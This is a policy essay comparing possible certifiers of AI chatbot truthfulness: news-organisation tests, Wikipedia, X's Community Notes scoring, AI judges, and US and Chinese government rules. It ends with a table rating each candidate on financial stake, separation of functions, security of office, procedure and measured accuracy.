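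The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They left a story unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it corrected the false premise at the start, analysed the claim accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI lost credit because it repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph. Google disagreed with the method, saying that many "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in normal use. NPR's rule seems reasonable for readers who stop after the opening lines, but a different rule would have given different scores, so a certifier should publish its rule before testing.

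All 15 stories were false, so a chatbot that denied every claim would have passed. A fair version of the test would include true stories that sound like propaganda. The choice of stories also favours one political outlook, because falsehoods from Washington or Kyiv could not appear. A chatbot with internet access might score well by repeating a published fact-check, in which case the test would measure agreement with fact-checkers more than the ability to weigh evidence.

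The companies' responses show the risk of reusing test questions. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which its search summaries had failed, Microsoft's search engine stopped producing summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some answers. A second test with the same questions would show an improvement even if the products still failed on all other false stories.

NewsGuard sells information about false claims to technology companies, so some of the companies it tests are potential customers. It also left the companies' names out of its monthly audits for the first year, until NewsGuard (2025) published scores for each chatbot. News organisations have a different interest, because they compete with AI assistants for an audience. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged four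 assistants and found that they routinely misrepresented the news. The journalists knew the subject well, but their employers were in a similar position to the optometrists in *Gibson v. Berryhill*, who competed with the people they were going to judge.

### Crowds

Wikipedia's volunteers settle a huge number of factual disputes without pay. Their basic rule is that an article should report what reliable sources have published, so they mostly choose and summarise records. Anyone can read an article's whole history and the arguments behind each change. Nobody can buy a verdict from the community as a whole, though paid editors try to evade its rules.

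On contested subjects, what a Wikipedia article says can depend on who is willing to argue longest. In January 2025 the English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers, barred several editors from articles on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict for their conduct. The committee does not rule on what an article should say, so no one on Wikipedia gives the final verdict that a certifier would. A body that took its labels from Wikipedia would need to save a dated version and check the sources itself.

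Wikipedia is also becoming more closely connected to the models. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity were paying for fast access to its content. The fees are a small part of the foundation's income, and its staff do not write the articles. Machine-written text is a more serious problem for labels. Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff estimated in 2024 that about 5 per cent of new English articles contained a significant amount of it. In 2025 the editors made it easier to delete obviously machine-written articles, but they cannot catch everything, and a benchmark that includes what they miss could grade a model against its own earlier mistakes.

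Community Notes, on the social network X, does give verdicts. Volunteers write short corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them as helpful or not. In its basic form, the program that chooses which notes to publish models each rating as

rating = μ + *u* + *n* + *fg*,

where *μ* is the average rating, *u* is how generous this rater is and *n* is how helpful the note is. The terms *f* and *g* place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoint, which the program infers from past ratings. It publishes a note if *n* is at least 0.4.

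A majority cannot get a note published simply by outvoting everyone else. Suppose *μ* is 0.2, raters are equally generous, and 90 raters have *f* = 1 while 10 have *f* = −1. If the 90 all approve of a note and the 10 all reject it, the note has 90 per cent approval. Solving 0.2 + *n* + *g* = 1 and 0.2 + *n* − *g* = 0 gives *n* = 0.3, which is too low for the program to publish the note. If 70 per cent of each group approves of a note, then *g* = 0 and *n* = 0.5, and the program publishes it. (The real program also shrinks its estimates towards zero, which this example ignores.)

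Published notes seem to be accurate. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) checked 205 published notes about COVID-19 vaccines for the medical journal *JAMA* and judged 97.5 per cent entirely accurate. But in a 2025 study of 1.76 million notes, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that X had left more than 90 per cent unpublished. An unpublished note may be wrong, one-sided or rated by too few people, so a certifier could not take the lack of a published note to mean that a claim is unsettled. The method also fails when one camp refuses to accept a well-supported fact.

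Crowds depend on professionals too. Nadav Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, found that notes cite fact-checking organisations up to five times as often as earlier research had reported. If those organisations lose their funding, the notes will probably get worse. X belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of Grok. The volunteers are independent of that group, but it controls the program that counts their ratings, although it publishes the code.

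### AI judges

A language model can judge thousands of answers overnight for very little money. It has no money or job at stake, but its developer has a stake in the result and can change or withdraw the model at any time.

Models often prefer their own answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether those answers are better, using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with known solutions. Strong models preferred their own answers mostly because they were right. But when their own answers were wrong, strong models were more likely than weak ones to still prefer them. Having models reason at length before judging reduced this bias. The result suggests that self-preference does the most damage on the items where a second opinion is most useful, though newer models may behave differently.

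Barring a model from judging its own developer's case does not fully remove bias. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Dawei Li and colleagues showed that an AI judge also favours models trained on text the judge generated. Many developers train on text from other companies' models, and they do not always disclose which ones. A certifier that uses AI judges should therefore ask each developer where its synthetic training data came from.

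Better evidence may help AI judges more than better instructions. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes research on giving models curated evidence, and warns that the collection must cover many topics, stay up to date and handle conflicting sources. Whoever curates it does much of the certifier's work, and so should meet the same conditions on shares, funding and dismissal.

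A certifier may know less than the system it judges. *Truthful AI*, by Evans and colleagues, raises this problem, which affects human judges even more. Suppose a certifier is right on 95 per cent of true-or-false claims and a model on 99 per cent, with independent errors. They will disagree on 5.9 per cent of claims, and the certifier will be wrong in about 84 per cent of those disagreements. Training on its labels would therefore make the model worse.

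This is no longer remote, at least in mathematics. The Yang–Mills committee relied on a kernel to check the steps of OpenAI's proof. When no program can check a claim, a certifier can treat the model's disagreement as a challenge and ask for the evidence, as Huang and colleagues' students did with their fact-checkers.

Evans and colleagues also suggest questioning the system about its own statements, for example by asking whether the user would change their mind after researching the matter independently. This works only if the system answers honestly. A certifier also should not simply defer to the stronger model, because the 99 per cent figure in the example is an assumption, and nobody has such a figure for disputed questions about wages or war.

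### Governments

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it should not favour dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

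The truth-seeking principle would suit almost any certifier, but the order's choice of example is a problem because officials who look for errors in one political direction will mostly find errors in that direction. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Sellers must provide documents about their models and a way for users to report bad outputs, and contracts must make compliance a condition. The guidance provides no answer key or neutral body to decide whether a reported output was false, so in practice the agency buying the model decides.

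A second order, on 11 December 2025, directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the order singled out Colorado's AI law, which the state has since revised. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to propose a policy statement and took comments until the end of that month. It appears not to have adopted a final version by early December.

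The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is mostly about deception. Under it, a company might be deceiving consumers if it steers a model away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law, but it might avoid this by being truthful about the model's aims. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that ordinary mistakes caused by technical limits would not break the law by themselves, though exaggerating a model's reliability could.

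A rule against hidden steering needs fewer labels than a rule against falsehood, since officials can compare what a developer told users with what it did. But somebody still has to decide whether steering made an output less accurate. Suppose a model ranks job applicants by how closely they resemble people a firm hired in the past, and a state requires an adjustment because the firm used to reject women. One side will say the adjustment distorts a truthful output, and the other will say the original ranking was never true in any useful sense. Certifying the original ranking as truthful would settle this dispute about fairness without evidence.

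The Commission would also be a poor judge of such disputes, because it can both accuse a developer and decide the case, and because after *Slaughter* the President can dismiss commissioners whose verdicts he dislikes. The extent of its power to override state laws is also in doubt (Jung 2026, *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*).

In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object on principle that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". They write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, and want the FTC to withdraw the proposal and return to ordinary consumer protection.

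The leading American case on the point is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, falsely said at a public meeting in 2007 that he held the Medal of Honor, the country's highest military award. A federal law made this lie a crime, but the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected the idea that false statements lack constitutional protection simply because they are false. He feared that the government could otherwise compile a list of subjects on which falsehoods were crimes. Two other justices agreed with the result but thought a narrower law might survive. Congress passed one in 2013, aimed at people who lie about medals for money or other tangible benefits.

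*Alvarez* would make it hard for an American government to punish a developer merely because its model contradicted an official label. Fraud and defamation remain punishable, and a government has more freedom when it decides what to buy. A public body could also issue advisory labels, much like the online database of medal winners that Kennedy suggested would expose liars without punishing anyone. Governments already produce many of the records that labels rely on. The ODI, a British institute that promotes open data, built a benchmark of over 22,000 questions and answers from the British government's website and used it to test 11 models. An official source can settle what a benefit rule says, but it should not be the only source on whether the benefit works.

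China regulates the accuracy of models directly. An April 2023 draft of its rules for generative AI would have required output to be true and accurate. The final version, in force since August 2023, requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, write clear labelling rules and check samples of their labels. Under a 2024 technical standard, the same person may not both label and review data in one task. These are sensible procedures, and few American developers have to follow similar ones. But the 2023 rules also require content to uphold "core socialist values", and no independent body can overrule the state on what is true.

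In a 2026 NewsGuard test of ten pro-China falsehoods, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53 per cent of the time (Mediaweek, *Study*, 2026). The test does not isolate the effect of the rules, and it shares the weakness of using only false claims. A government can also influence models without any rule about accuracy. NPR describes a study in *Nature* that found models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. The researchers think state control of the media affected what the models learnt. Careful labelling procedures give little protection if the certifier's records come from a press that the government controls.

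Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell make the best-known case for a legal duty in *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024). They worry about "careless speech", meaning confident, plausible answers with small errors, missing context or misleading references. One such answer does little harm, but millions could gradually degrade what a society knows. They find that European law leaves a gap because it imposes duties of truthfulness mainly on particular professions and public bodies. They propose a duty on the companies that provide language models, with the standard set through open, democratic processes instead of inside the companies.

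They answer the objection about an arbiter of truth by pointing out that developers already decide privately what models will treat as true. Refusing a public role leaves that arrangement in place. Citizens can reasonably decide how careful a medical chatbot must be, which errors matter most and when it must mention uncertainty, but a vote cannot establish whether tolverin prevents strokes. A legal duty of care, with courts judging whether a developer took reasonable steps, would therefore be safer than a statute that made any official's labels binding, though it could still be abused where courts are weak.

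### One certifier or several

A single certifier would be consistent and clearly responsible for any bad label. But it would also be the obvious target for anyone who wanted to influence what models say, and its mistakes would reach every model trained on its labels. Several certifiers can expose each other's errors, as FutureHouse and Scale AI did when they reached different error rates for the same exam.

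The protection that extra certifiers give depends on who chooses between them. Suppose each certifier has a 10 per cent chance of being under a developer's influence, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that the developer gets its way |
|---|---|
| One certifier | 10% |
| Three certifiers, and the majority decides | 2.8% |
| Three certifiers, and the developer picks one | 27.1% |

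A developer that can choose its certifier needs only one of the three to be willing to do what it wants. The problem remains even if the certifiers are honest, because their scores will differ by chance. If five of them score the same model with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the highest score will on average be about 2.3 points above the model's true result, and the developer can advertise that score.

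Evidence from other industries suggests that certifiers also become more lenient when they compete for customers. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) studied the growth of Fitch, the third large American rating agency. As Fitch gained business, ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's rose and predicted default less accurately. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and drivers whose cars failed were more likely to go elsewhere next time.

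The case for several certifiers is therefore strong only if developers cannot choose among them. Full Fact, NPR and the European broadcasters tested chatbots without needing an invitation, so a developer could not have stopped them by hiring a more lenient certifier. Where certifiers do need a contract, they can be picked at random instead of by the developer, and the contract can require the developer to publish every score it receives.

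The 2.8 per cent figure also holds only if the certifiers are independent. If one company funds all three, it may be able to influence them together, and a majority vote then gives no protection. This is a practical concern because fact-checkers rely on Meta. Three certifiers with different funders, training and political critics are better than ten that all depend on the same programme.

None of the existing candidates does well on all five questions. Full Fact is the most open, and Community Notes has some of the better evidence of accuracy, though only for the notes it publishes.

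| Candidate | Financial stake | Separation of functions | Security of office | Procedure | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | High: they sell the models | Weak: one company labels, trains and scores | Weak: managers control the staff | Varies; outsiders rarely have a right to challenge | Audits have found many faulty answer keys |
| Forum AI | High: evaluation fees, data sales and a rival's investment | Moderate: experts set standards and AI judges apply them | Weak: depends on customers and investors | Methods published; no independent appeal | AI judges agree with its experts 86% of the time |
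| Full Fact | Moderate: a quarter of 2025 income from Meta and Google | Weak between questions, verdicts and scoring; trains no chatbot under test | Weak: Google's withdrawal contributed to 11 job cuts | Strong: questions and answers published | Open to checking, but only 22 questions |
| NPR and NewsGuard | Low for NPR; moderate for NewsGuard | Moderate: NewsGuard gave verdicts and NPR scored | Moderate: developers cannot stop the test | Scoring rule published | Every story was false, so over-denial went unnoticed |
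| Wikipedia | Low for most editors | Weak: editors gather evidence and judge it | Strong: volunteers have no post to lose | Very open, but no final verdict | Varies by subject |
| Community Notes | Low for raters, high for X's owner | Moderate: others rate each writer's note | Moderate: X controls the program | Open code and data; most notes never appear | 97.5% of 205 vaccine notes entirely accurate |
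| AI judges | Their developers' stake | Weak if the judge and the tested model are related | None: the developer can change them | Reasons available, but not always reliable | Good on many checkable tasks; biased towards their own errors |
| US government | Political more than financial | Weak: the FTC can accuse and judge | Weak since *Slaughter* | Public comment on policy; no procedure for labels | No answer key to check |
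| Chinese government | Political more than financial | Required between labelling and review | None against the state | Required checks, but no independent appeal | Providers check samples of their own labels |
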